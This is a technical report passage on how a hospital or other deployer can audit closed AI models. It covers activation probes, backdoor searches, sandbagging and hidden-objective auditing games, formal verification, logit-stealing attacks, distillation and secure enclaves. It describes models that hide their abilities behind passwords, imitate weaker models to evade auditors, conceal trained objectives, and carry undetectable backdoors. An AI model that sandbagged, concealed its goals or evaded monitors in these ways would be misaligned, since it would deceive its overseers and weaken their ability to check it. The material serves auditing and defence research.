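The remaining option needs no cooperation from the provider. The hospital gives each letter and the closed model's answer to an open-weight model on its own machines, and trains a head on that model's activations. Obeso and colleagues found that verifiers reading other models' text usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their performance on their own model's text, which suggests that much of what they detect is in the text rather than in the internal state of the model that wrote it. Goodfire reports that when it used a separate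 model to detect personal data for Rakuten, a probe on that model scored 96%, compared with 51% when the same model judged the text directly. Adding a prompt before the probe reads the activations, as described earlier, could help here too, since OpenAI found that this also outperformed asking the model directly.

The hospital has no access to what the closed model computed but did not write. No reader could recover the awareness of being tested that appeared only in Claude Mythos Preview's activations. A weaker reader may also lack the information needed to detect a stronger model's mistakes. In Obeso and colleagues' tests, every verifier did worse on text from larger models, and the largest model used had 70 billion parameters. One advantage is that updating the closed model does not change the reader's activations for a given text. The head will still run, but the hospital has to check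 whether it detects the new model's mistakes.

The hospital can start with the open reader and a text-only judge, then ask the provider for one trial. The provider would train a head on the same labelled letters and return scores for a further set whose labels the hospital had withheld. It would not release the model's weights or activations for the trial. If, at the same number of false alarms, the provider's head catches missed cancers that the hospital's own verifiers do not, the hospital has a reason to pay for continued access to the closed model's activations.

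## Searching for hidden behaviour and proving its absence

A verifier trained on a model's past mistakes learns nothing about a mistake the model has never made. Suppose somebody has planted a backdoor in the hospital's model that makes it label any letter containing a particular five-token phrase "routine", while it sorts all other letters normally. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible phrases, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 300 billion years.

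The 3/n rule doesn't help here, because it covers only failures on ordinary post. Comparing digests doesn't help either if the backdoor was there before the hospital recorded its first digest. But computing with the weights allows searches that don't have to try every phrase in turn.

### Gradients, noise and fine-tuning

A gradient-guided search starts with an arbitrary phrase and estimates which changes would push the label furthest towards "routine". One calculation roughly estimates the effect of each of the 500,000 ways to change a single token in a five-token phrase. The software tries the most promising changes, recalculates and repeats. This works if a partly correct phrase has a small effect on the model. An attacker can defeat the search by training the model to ignore near misses.

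Other tests alter a copy of the model. In a fine-tuning test, the tester trains the copy on a few examples and measures it again. If its score jumps after too few examples to have taught it much, the ability was probably there already. A tester can also add small random changes to the weights. This noise normally makes a model worse, but if something in the model is suppressing its performance, the noise may disrupt it and raise the score.

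A provider could run all of these tests on request and return the suspicious phrases or the scores from before and after fine-tuning. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) therefore places gradient-based backdoor detection and before-and-after fine-tuning comparisons in access tiers below full white-box access.

The hospital has more reason to rely on the provider's test results if it fears that an outsider poisoned the training data, because the provider also wants to find the backdoor. If an army fears that the provider planted the backdoor, it would need its own copy of the weights or proof of which model the provider tested, since the provider could run the tests on a copy without the backdoor.

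### What altering a model can reveal

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared tests that change a model's input with tests that change the model itself. They used eight methods to suppress dangerous biological knowledge in the open-weight model Llama 3 8B. They then tried to recover the knowledge from 65 versions of the model, using five input attacks and six kinds of tampering with the weights or activations.

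After the most successful treatment, the model scored 26% on a multiple-choice biology test, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 70% for the original model. The best input attack raised the score only to 28%, so a tester limited to text would probably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. But the best tampering attack raised the score to 66%.

Fine-tuning used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps. For six of the eight methods, a single step recovered more than 25 percentage points, which is hard to explain as new learning. One method mostly resisted fine-tuning, but the models it produced were poor at writing fluently.

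The better of two kinds of fine-tuning matched or beat the best input attack on 64 of the 65 versions. Che and colleagues therefore suggest using fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what an unknown input attack might achieve. Private attacks from the UK AI Security Institute did better than fine-tuning on five versions, so the estimate isn't a strict upper limit. All 65 versions also came from one fairly small model.

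This gives the hospital reason to doubt a vendor that claims to have trained a fault out of its model. Suppose the model used to under-rate letters from one group of patients. The fault may no longer appear in its answers but still be easy to bring back, which matters if anyone plans to fine-tune the model again. If no further fine-tuning is planned, the hospital's labelled letters are better evidence of what its patients will experience.

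### Catching a model that underperforms

A model is sandbagging when it conceals its true abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a contest run by the UK AI Security Institute to see whether auditors could detect this. A red team prepared five models. Two underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless, though two of them had odd habits meant to attract suspicion.

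The auditors received the weights of all five models. In the first phase, they could read transcripts, try different prompts and run probes, but they couldn't train the models. After 160 person-hours, they had classified one of the five correctly. They were confident that only one model, Cedar, was fit to deploy, but Cedar was a sandbagger that had learned to imitate the probabilities of a weaker model, so its wrong answers looked like honest mistakes. A probe for deception flagged Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust it enough to act on it. Similar probes gave false alarms on other models, for example when a model used double negatives.

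In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They had time to train four of the five, each on a single correct answer to a test question, and checked whether its scores on the other questions improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply and the auditors caught it, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly.

The auditors missed Oak, a model that underperformed only on hacking challenges. Its password was a list of tools indented by two spaces instead of the usual four. The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on those challenges, and their confidence that it was sandbagging fell from 93% to 49%. A later test showed that one correct example would have raised its score on the challenges by about 35 percentage points.

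Even a large improvement did not prove sandbagging, because training sometimes helped harmless models too. One gained ten points on a set of science questions. Adding noise to a model was even less reliable. When the researchers tried it after the contest, the best noisy copies scored on average 9% above the starting score on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% above on tasks where it was not.

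The auditors had the weights and still got most of the models wrong. Having the weights lets auditors search for hidden behaviour but doesn't guarantee that they will find it. The most useful test needed only some correct answers and a way to fine-tune a copy of the model. The hospital already has thousands of letters labelled by consultants, so it could run the same test through a provider's fine-tuning interface.

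Taylor and colleagues recommend using such training to remove underperformance, whether or not anyone can show it was deliberate. The hospital would then have to validate the fine-tuned model as a new configuration. They also warn that password-locked models may be easier to fix than a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal.

### The hidden-objective game

In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams of researchers the more open-ended problem of investigating a model with a hidden objective without knowing what the objective was. The model sought high scores from reward models, the automated graders that developers use in training, by exploiting their biases. Anthropic had also trained it to conceal this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

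Four teams are too few to show which tools mattered, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* therefore gave the game to AI auditors, which can start afresh each time. A single auditor succeeded in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many auditors run in parallel raised this to 42%. Anthropic found that tools for reading the model's internals and a search tool for its training data were key to winning. It had used the game while developing the auditors, so these success rates may not carry over to other models.

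The training data mattered because the model had learned about the graders' biases from documents that described them. An auditor who searched the data for an odd habit could find a document explaining it. A deployer that downloads an open-weight model without its training data cannot run this search, while a closed provider could run it for a customer and release only the relevant passages.

In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the game with Llama 3.3 70B and found that simple black-box methods failed. The model almost never confessed, even when the tester wrote the start of its reply. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into often interpretable features. One feature became active when the model exploited a bias, for example by recommending a film or quoting a country's population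 for no good reason. This suggests that one internal mechanism produced several unrelated habits. The researchers don't know whether a team that didn't already know the objective would have worked out what the feature meant.

### When black-box auditing does as well

*AuditBench* tested auditing tools on a larger scale, using 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or flattering the user, and had been further trained not to confess to it. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and now dated model, which made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour after each investigation.

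The auditor identified 35.5% of the behaviours using ordinary chat. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internal states. It had the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, with a second AI model writing many varied openings. Of two similar tools, one had the model continue a reply begun for it, and the other had it write the user's side of the conversation. These raised success to between 51% and 54%.

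White-box tools raised the auditor's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on versions that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On versions with stronger training against confession, the tools lowered it by three to four percentage points. The auditor sometimes followed false leads or failed to see what a useful clue meant. A stronger auditor might make better use of the same tools.

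The successful black-box tools still required more access than many customers have, because the auditor had to control the raw text that the model continued. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) reports that starting the model's reply for it also worked better than internal methods. A provider can give auditors this control without revealing activations or weights, but it may hesitate because the control can also help people get past a model's safety training.

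*Pando* (2026) compared prompting with white-box methods, which require internal access, on models whose explanations of their decisions were honest, missing or misleading. When the explanations were honest, prompting matched or beat every white-box method. When they were missing or misleading, gradients that identified the influential parts of the input helped, but most other white-box methods did not.

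*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in clinical models and found that the value of internal tools depended on the bias. All three tools helped auditors find racial bias, but steering made age bias harder to find. Black-box auditors did better on models that mentioned their bias more often (correlation 0.79). The hospital may therefore find age bias more easily by questioning its model than by reading its activations, provided the model mentions the bias in its answers.

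A hidden, narrow loyalty to one person or organisation is much harder to detect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), five black-box techniques detected nothing even when auditors knew what conditions activated the loyalty. Detection rose modestly once auditors knew whom the model served. An army could test for loyalty to a short list of likely beneficiaries, but the list would have to include the right one.

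### Looking for the trigger itself

Some tools search for the trigger phrase directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model reproduce the poisoned examples it memorised in training. It then picks out recurring phrases and ranks them by their effect on the model's output probabilities and on its attention, which determines how tokens influence one another. The scanner therefore needs some access to the model's internals, but a provider could run it.

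The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss backdoors whose triggers depend on context, or models that an attacker has trained not to respond to inputs that only resemble the trigger.

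*ToxScreen* (2026) provides about 800 backdoored models, with up to 70 billion parameters, for testing this kind of search. Its auditors have the weights but not the training data, like many deployers that download an open-weight model.

A deployer that has already seen the backdoor in action has a better chance. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who plant a trigger only by choosing the labels on poisoned training examples. This attack works only if training teaches the model to distinguish inputs that contain the trigger from those that don't. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for any efficient method to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor this way either.

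In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective for the attacker and impossible for the defender to reconstruct, which is consistent with this argument. But the argument depends on the defender having representative examples of the trigger. The hospital has none before an incident, and access to the weights doesn't provide them.

### Proving a property for every input

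Formal verification tries to prove that no input in a stated region breaks a rule. The software starts with a range for each input and calculates the range of values each part of the network could produce.

Suppose a tiny network takes two scaled measurements, x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1, and marks a patient "urgent" if its score is above zero:

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 2)

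score = a − 0.6b

Over this region, a lies between 1 and 3, and b between 0 and 2. Combining the smallest a with the largest b gives a minimum score of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the software can't yet prove that every patient in the region gets "urgent". But those two extremes never occur together. If the software splits the region at x₁ = 2.5, the minimum becomes 0.1 in the lower half and 0.3 in the upper half. Both are above zero, so the proof covers all of the infinitely many possible inputs in the region.

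The classic example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Researchers compressed its large table of advice into 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible manoeuvres. In 2017, researchers at Stanford proved that some of these networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching within stated ranges.

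Each of those networks has about 13,000 weights. The model that Che and colleagues altered has roughly 600,000 times as many. Ranges tend to widen as they pass through more layers, and the number of splits can grow exponentially.

Besides the problem of size, the user must state the rule precisely. Engineers can define "directly ahead" with an angle, but nobody has a formula for which referral letters are urgent. The hospital can state narrower rules, for example that changing the patient's age from 54 to any other adult age must not make the model label a particular letter "routine". If the model's answers don't vary between runs, the hospital can prove that the model follows this rule by submitting the letter once for each adult age, without access to the weights.

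Formal verification needs the weights, but the provider can run it. It differs from the proofs of inference described earlier, such as FlashProve, which can show which model produced a token but not that the model would behave properly on every other letter.

### Guarantees from noisy queries

Randomised smoothing gives a statistical guarantee from queries alone. The deployer adds random noise to an input many times, runs the model on each noisy copy and uses the most common label. A small change to the input can't affect the vote much, because the noisy copies of the original and changed inputs largely overlap.

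Suppose all 1,000 noisy copies of one patient's measurements get the label "urgent". By the 3/n rule, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true probability of that label, p, is at least 0.997. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the label is safe within this distance of the original input:

radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, about 2.75 here. With σ = 0.5, no change smaller than about 1.37 can alter the majority label.

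The guarantee covers the vote, not the model's answer to a single query. It holds whatever is inside the model, even if a malicious provider built it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) analyse a similar method as a defence against backdoors. They point out that the defence fails if the attacker can make changes larger than the protected distance, and that adding more noise to extend that distance makes the model less accurate.

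Smoothing suits a model that takes measurements as input, such as Epic's sepsis model, better than one that takes letters, because the hospital can't add numerical noise to a word like "lump". It could delete words at random from copies of the letter and take a vote among the model's outputs, which requires a different formula, but some copies would lose the only word that made the letter urgent. At 1,000 runs per letter, the hospital would also need 300,000 runs a day.

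### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no practical test can detect some backdoors. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key and sells rejected applicants a small change to their application, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that gets the loan approved. The paper gives separate results for a bank that can only query the model and a bank that holds its weights.

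| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer |
| What the bank can use | Queries | Weights, architecture and training data |
| Assumption | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse | Certain lattice or statistical problems are hard |
| What the company alters | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
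| Whether seeing triggered inputs helps outsiders make more | No | Yes |

The black-box result uses digital signatures. The company adds a component that treats part of each application as a signature and approves the loan if the signature is valid. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature. The altered model gives the same answer as the original on every other application, and the bank can't find an application that reveals the difference in any practical amount of time. A nearly correct signature has no effect, so gradients can't guide a search for a valid one.

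A bank with the weights might notice the added component, because the construction isn't designed to hide it. But the bank couldn't produce a valid signature to show what the component does. Fine-tuning might not remove the component either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to rebuild any network so that further gradient training leaves it unchanged, though a model that never responds to training would probably arouse suspicion.

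The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. It applies to networks whose first-layer weights are chosen at random and whose training adjusts only the last layer. The company draws the first-layer weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret pattern, the key. Adding the key to any input reverses the network's answer. Even with all the weights and training data, the bank can't tell this network from one without the backdoor unless it can solve a problem assumed to be hard. For one kind of network, that problem concerns lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Anyone who has both an original input and its altered version can subtract one from the other to find the key, and then use the backdoor too.

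The white-box result also limits formal verification. For these networks, no fast, sound verifier can reliably certify even the honest ones as safe against changes as large as the key. A sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network against such changes, so if a fast one could reliably certify the honest networks, the bank could use it to tell the two apart, which the theorem rules out.

Neither result shows that someone could hide a backdoor in a large language model from a tester who holds its weights. The white-box construction doesn't cover training that adjusts every layer, as ordinary training does, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a backdoor would survive ordinary training. Kaneko's more hopeful result is compatible with theirs because it excludes attackers who tamper with the weights or the randomness of training.

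Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training itself. The company could prove that it ran the agreed procedure on the agreed data, using random numbers that the bank supplied or that several independent servers generated together. This would cost considerably more than ordinary training. It also works only if the customer knows exactly how to train the model and is buying only computing power. A hospital that licenses a finished model also relies on the provider's expertise, which Goldwasser and colleagues consider a much harder case.

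## Research interfaces that expose internals without releasing weights

A provider could run probes, gradient searches and fine-tuning tests on its own machines, but the hospital would need a way to request them. Most proposals build on structured access, which *Structured access* (Shevlane, 2022) described as controlled, arm's-length use of a model that stays with its developer. The controls are meant to prevent harmful use and to stop people from getting around the limits by modifying or copying the model, which anyone who has downloaded the weights can do.

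Shevlane also suggested that researchers could give the developer a tool to run on the model and get back only the results. A common criticism of such arrangements is that they centralise power, because the developer decides who gets access and to what.

### What researchers asked for

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) tried to work out which functions outsiders need. They collected 66 AI safety papers, starting from the publications of five AI organisations and adding papers that cited them, and recorded how each team had accessed its model. They also interviewed 12 researchers.

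In 32 of the papers, the researchers studied a model that they or their organisation had built. Another 22 used open models, six used only a provider's interface, and six used a mixture. Five of the six interface-only papers evaluated a model's abilities or safety. None of the 25 papers on interpretability, which studies how models work inside, relied on an interface alone. The sample starts from AI companies' own publications, so it probably overstates how many researchers have inside access. Still, it suggests that the interfaces of the time were useful mainly for testing outputs.

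Seven interviewees, all academics, said that limited access had determined which projects they pursued. Eight interviewees complained that they knew too little about the models they studied. One researcher attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had probably never had such training.

Bucknall and Trager recommended a "research API" that would give trusted researchers five additions to the usual service: logits and control over sampling, fine-tuning, stable versions, families of related models, and more information about each model. A hospital would want the first three for its own reasons. They left out activations and weights because they considered them too sensitive and thought the methods that used them were immature. The second reason is weaker now that Anthropic runs activation probes on live traffic.

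### One request, step by step

A working interface to the internals of open-weight models already exists. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python library, NNsight, and a shared service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), that runs NNsight requests on large models. Suppose the hospital has trained a verifier head for one of these models, with weights w and constant b, and wants to score a new answer.

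1. The hospital's code names the model, a layer and an operation: take the activations h at the last token, multiply them by w and add b. NNsight records these steps without running them. The hospital's computer holds an outline of the model, with no weights.
2. NNsight turns the steps into a graph. A "getter" reads a value from the model, and a "setter" writes an altered value back. The verifier needs only a getter, while steering needs a setter as well.
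3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has the model loaded.
4. NDIF runs the text through the model and carries out the hospital's steps along the way. It returns only the values that the hospital marked for saving, in this case one number.

In the paper's example, the user sets three neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B to a value of 10 while the model continues the words "The truth is the". The model then produces a word like "lie" where it would have produced "truth".

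Many NDIF users can share one copy of the model because each graph changes only that user's run. Anthropic's internal system Garçon let researchers run any code they liked, so each needed a separate copy. For models of 3 billion parameters or more, sending an experiment to NDIF was faster than running it on a dedicated research computer. NDIF was also much faster than Petals, which sends activations to the user for editing and then back again. A provider that returns only a score therefore reveals less and moves less data than one that returns activations.

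Newer software gives up some of this flexibility for speed. The announcement of *vLLM-Lens*, a plugin for the serving program vLLM, reports that the plugin ran 8 to 44 times faster than the alternatives on a single graphics processor, though a planned version of NNsight would close the gap. The plugin can apply probes and steering to different requests in the same batch, according to its documentation, *vLLM-lens*. A provider should therefore be able to serve the hospital's probe alongside ordinary traffic.

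The weights of NDIF's models are already public, so it doesn't have to keep them secret. NNsight even lets users write training loops and weight updates. A closed provider would have to add a filter that permits only certain layers and operations, limits what users can save and rounds the results. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues consider it technically feasible for companies to adopt NDIF's approach while protecting their parameters, and encourage them to do so.

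### What providers offer in late 2026

Bucknall and Trager catalogued three companies' commercial interfaces in August 2023. Only OpenAI's returned log-probabilities, for up to five tokens at a time, and none let customers read or change activations. Access to log-probabilities has since shrunk in some places.

| Function | Ordinary customers | Selected organisations | Proposed for outside evaluators |
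|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities | Some OpenAI models with reasoning off; reportedly none from Gemini 3.X | No standard offer known | AL2 |
| Raw reasoning | No standard offer known | Some evaluators | AL1 |
| Fine-tuning | OpenAI's base GPT-3 models in 2023; later offers vary by model | No standard offer known | AL2, with custom loss functions at AL3 |
| Activations | No standard offer known | No standard offer known | Selected ones at AL2 in RUSI's version, all at AL3 |
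| Steering | No standard offer known | No standard offer known | AL3 in RUSI's version |
| Weaker or no safeguards | No standard offer known | Vetted users in cybersecurity and biomedicine | AL1 |

The last column lists proposals, mostly from Charnock and colleagues, that no company is bound to follow. The European code of practice comes closer to an obligation. According to Hurel and colleagues, companies that sign it commit to giving independent evaluators access to internal components and unmitigated versions "where appropriate". That commitment doesn't cover a hospital that only buys the model, because the hospital isn't an evaluator.

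In practice, evaluators have had modest access. Charnock and colleagues note that some evaluators have received models' written reasoning, but that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo's work with OpenAI involved more access than most evaluations, since researchers could edit o3's reasoning midway.

Companies have been more willing to relax safeguards for vetted customers. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies cybersecurity researchers' identities and gives them more permissive models. Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names, as it explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is generally available, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. Neither programme provides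 access to activations.

The forum post *Model access for third-parties* warns that the gap between what a company's employees and outsiders can do with its models may widen, and argues that outside safety researchers should make closing it a priority. The hospital can't yet buy access comparable to what employees have.

### How logits reveal a model's width

Providers have a technical reason to be careful with log-probabilities. In the last step of its calculation, a language model multiplies a list of d activations, h, by a fixed matrix W to get one logit for each token in its vocabulary:

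z = W h

The model's width, d, might be 8,192 while its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, so the 100,000 logits depend on only 8,192 numbers.

Consider a toy model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose rows in W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Activations of (2, 1) give logits of (2, 1, 3), (1, 3) gives (1, 3, 4), and (4, 0) gives (4, 0, 4). The third logit is always the sum of the first two, so every set of logits lies on one plane in three-dimensional space. Someone who saw only the logits could work out that two numbers determine all three.

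In a full-size model, too, if an attacker collects n sets of logits and stacks them in a table, the table's rank (the number of independent directions in it) rises with n until it reaches d and then stops. With rounding errors, the attacker sees about d large components, followed by a sharp drop in size. Log-probabilities reveal nearly as much, because converting logits to log-probabilities subtracts the same number from every logit in a set, which adds at most one to the rank.

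The table also reveals W, up to an unknown change of coordinates. For any invertible matrix A, W A and A⁻¹h produce the same logits as W and h, so the attacker can't tell the two pairs apart.

Carlini and colleagues (2024) carried out this attack on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The interfaces returned only the most probable tokens, but a setting called logit bias let customers add a number to any token's logit. The researchers used it to make other tokens probable enough to be returned, then subtracted the bias to recover the original values. For less than $20, they extracted the whole final matrix of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, and found widths of 1,024 and 2,048. They also recovered the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its final matrix would cost less than $2,000.

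With a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, W has about 819 million weights, a little over 1% of a 70-billion-parameter model. The attack doesn't recover the weights in the layers underneath. OpenAI and Google nevertheless changed their interfaces to make it harder. Possible defences include stopping logit bias from affecting the returned log-probabilities, adding noise and limiting the number of queries. Some newer models return no log-probabilities at all, which prevents the attack but also removes an easy source of confidence scores.

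The hospital can avoid this trade-off because it only needs to compare "urgent" with "routine". The provider could return only the difference between those two logits. However many letters the hospital sends, the results would form a table with one row, which has a rank of at most one, so the attack can't find the model's width. The provider would have to fix the two labels in advance, because a customer who could choose new pairs for each request could rebuild the larger table.

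### Why activations are more sensitive

Bucknall and Trager warn that someone with comprehensive access to activations can approximately infer the weights without much difficulty. Suppose a customer can see the numbers that enter one matrix multiplication, x, and the numbers that come out, y:

y = M x

If x has 8,192 entries, 8,192 independent examples are enough to solve for every weight in M. Each token supplies one example, so 17 answers of 500 tokens could be enough if the values were exact. The customer could use the same answers to solve for other matrices.

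Solving for the weight matrices this way requires both the inputs and the outputs of the multiplication, so a customer who sees the activations at only one layer can't do it, though they immediately learn the model's width. A provider could therefore let the hospital read one layer at much lower risk than all of them, and Goyal and colleagues found that further layers added almost nothing to lie detection on average. Returning only a rounded probe score would reveal even less.

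### Distillation

A competitor can also copy much of a model's behaviour without recovering any weights. In distillation, it sends the model many prompts and trains its own model on the answers. Log-probabilities make this more efficient, because one response then shows how likely the model was to choose each of several tokens, but ordinary text is enough. Bucknall and Trager already described low-cost imitation of this kind in 2023.

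OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled its models. Hurel and colleagues point out that the allegation concerned abuse of OpenAI's interface, not illegal access. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique (Reuters, 2026, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*). One US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

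These accusations give American providers a reason to watch for customers who send huge numbers of varied prompts. They are a poor reason to refuse the hospital, whose 300 letters a day produce about 110,000 one-word labels a year. A competitor could use those labels to imitate the sorting of referral letters, but little else. A bank that generates long reports on thousands of subjects would be harder to distinguish from a distiller and might have to accept closer monitoring.

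### Matching functions to risks and controls

Hurel and colleagues' Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each of several security risks. "High" means the access is a main route for the attack, which would be significantly harder without it. The ratings draw on research, public incidents and three workshops. Hurel and colleagues, whose paper Google supported, call them indicative. This table gives the high ratings for the functions that matter most here, with some of the controls the paper lists for those risks.

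| Function | Risks rated high | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, including logits and reasoning | Bypassing safeguards | Time-limited testing, agreed procedures for disclosing flaws |
| Reading internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | Secure enclaves, no-export environments, session logs, notification of incidents |
| Changing internals, including fine-tuning | Manipulating the model, bypassing safeguards, misuse for real-world harm, access that outlasts its permission | Sandboxed fine-tuning, vetting, credentials that expire automatically |
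| System prompts and settings | None | Multifactor authentication and minimal privileges, for medium risks |
| Training data | Reconstructing the model's capabilities, accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval, privacy protection for data, secure handling |

Distillation falls under model theft, which the matrix rates as only a medium risk for access to outputs. That rating predates the September accusations, and a provider might now raise it for customers with very large accounts.

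The matrix's row for reading internals is too broad for deployers because it covers both activations and weights. The first theft risk it lists is direct copying of the weights. A hospital that receives one layer of activations can't copy the weights this way, and one that receives a single score could steal even less. A provider that applied the matrix as it stands could refuse a fairly safe request because of a risk that comes from giving access to weights.

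Hurel and colleagues rate manipulation as a high risk when outsiders can change a model's internals, but their table of mitigations has no entry for it. Sandboxed fine-tuning, which they list as a defence against bypassed safeguards, would help if the provider kept the altered copy away from other customers. NDIF applies each change to a single run, which would help with steering.

A thief with the hospital's password could use every function the hospital can, so the hospital also benefits from asking for a narrow interface. If its account can only submit letters and receive a label, a logit difference and a probe score, the thief gets very little of the model. Patients' letters would need separate protection.

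### What the provider still controls

A deployer can request an exact model version, but the provider chooses which model runs, and the substitution tests described earlier only partly check this. Even an honest provider could cause a mismatch. Bucknall and Trager suggest that a research interface might run separately from the commercial service, for better security. The hospital's probe would then read activations from one copy of the model while another copy labelled the letters. If the two copies differed in numerical precision or hidden prompts, the probe's scores might not apply to the labels the consultants were using.

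The provider also decides which requests to allow. It could permit a probe for urgency but refuse one for deception, or withdraw a function after a customer used it to find something embarrassing. Bucknall and Trager propose that a board independent of the provider's research should decide which outside projects to allow. A deployer would probably benefit more from a contract that lists the permitted layers and operations and keeps them available as long as the model is in use.

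Even a generous provider sees every request. The hospital's submitted graph shows which layer the hospital reads and what it calculates, and the accompanying letters show what it is testing. A provider could use this to tune the model to the tests, so the hospital should hold back some of its labelled letters.

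## Secure enclaves for testing and running closed models

When a provider runs the hospital's tests on its own machines, it can read the test letters, and the hospital has to trust that the scores come from the right model. A secure enclave, a hardware-protected part of a computer whose contents the operator cannot read, could reduce both problems. Attestation lets outsiders check which software is running inside the enclave. The provider supplies the weights and the hospital supplies the letters, and neither sees the other's input.

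### An enclave session, step by step

Suppose the hospital has held back 2,000 labelled letters and wants to know how many missed cancers its probe would catch on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how two organisations can run a test like this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a security design paper, explains how the enclave gets the key to the weights. Put together, a session goes roughly like this:

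1. The two sides agree on the code. The hospital writes its test against a mock model, which has the same interface as the real one but contains no secrets. Each side checks that the other's code cannot send data anywhere except through the agreed output.
2. Somebody builds the enclave software and publishes its digest. If the build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild the software from its source code and get an identical file, so one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a substitution.
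3. The enclave starts. Each layer of software, from the firmware upwards, hashes the next layer before handing over control. The chip creates a new key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory.
4. The hospital and the provider each send the enclave a fresh random number and ask for an attestation. The chip signs a report containing that number, the hashes from step 3 and a temporary public key that the enclave has just made. Each side checks the signature against the chipmaker's certificates and compares the hashes with the published ones. The random number stops anyone from replaying an old report.
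5. The provider's key server makes the same checks, then encrypts the key to the weights so that only the holder of the enclave's temporary private key can open it.
6. The encrypted weights and letters arrive, and the enclave decrypts them in protected memory.
7. The program runs the model and the probe, counts the cancers caught and missed, and releases only the results that both sides approved. The enclave then shuts down and destroys its memory key.

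The two sides can also check the enclave's attestation before uploading their test code. PySyft, open-source software from the nonprofit OpenMined, allows this by starting the enclave with a general program that runs only what both sides have approved.

Step 1 is difficult when the code is secret. A provider's inference code reveals the model's architecture, so the provider won't want the hospital to read it. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code. A tool then confirms that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data out. They reason that the trade secret lies in how the operations fit together, so no single operation reveals it. The hospital could therefore approve code it cannot read, provided no operation on the list has an overlooked way to send data out.

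### What each party still has to trust

The signing key comes from secret numbers that the chipmaker burns into each chip at the factory. According to Trask and colleagues, the machine's operator would have to collude with the chipmaker to read the enclave's contents or forge its reports. The hospital and the provider therefore cannot fully check several things.

| Possible failure | Who is exposed | What reduces the risk |
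|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker leaks or misuses its keys | Both sides | The chipmaker's reputation and security |
| The chip's closed firmware has a flaw | Both sides | Rejecting old firmware versions |
| The approved software has a hidden way out | Whichever side's data escapes | Code review and reproducible builds |
| The provider loads a model it doesn't sell | The hospital | A signed digest of the weights |
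| Whoever rents the enclave switches it off | Anyone relying on it | A contract and a backup |

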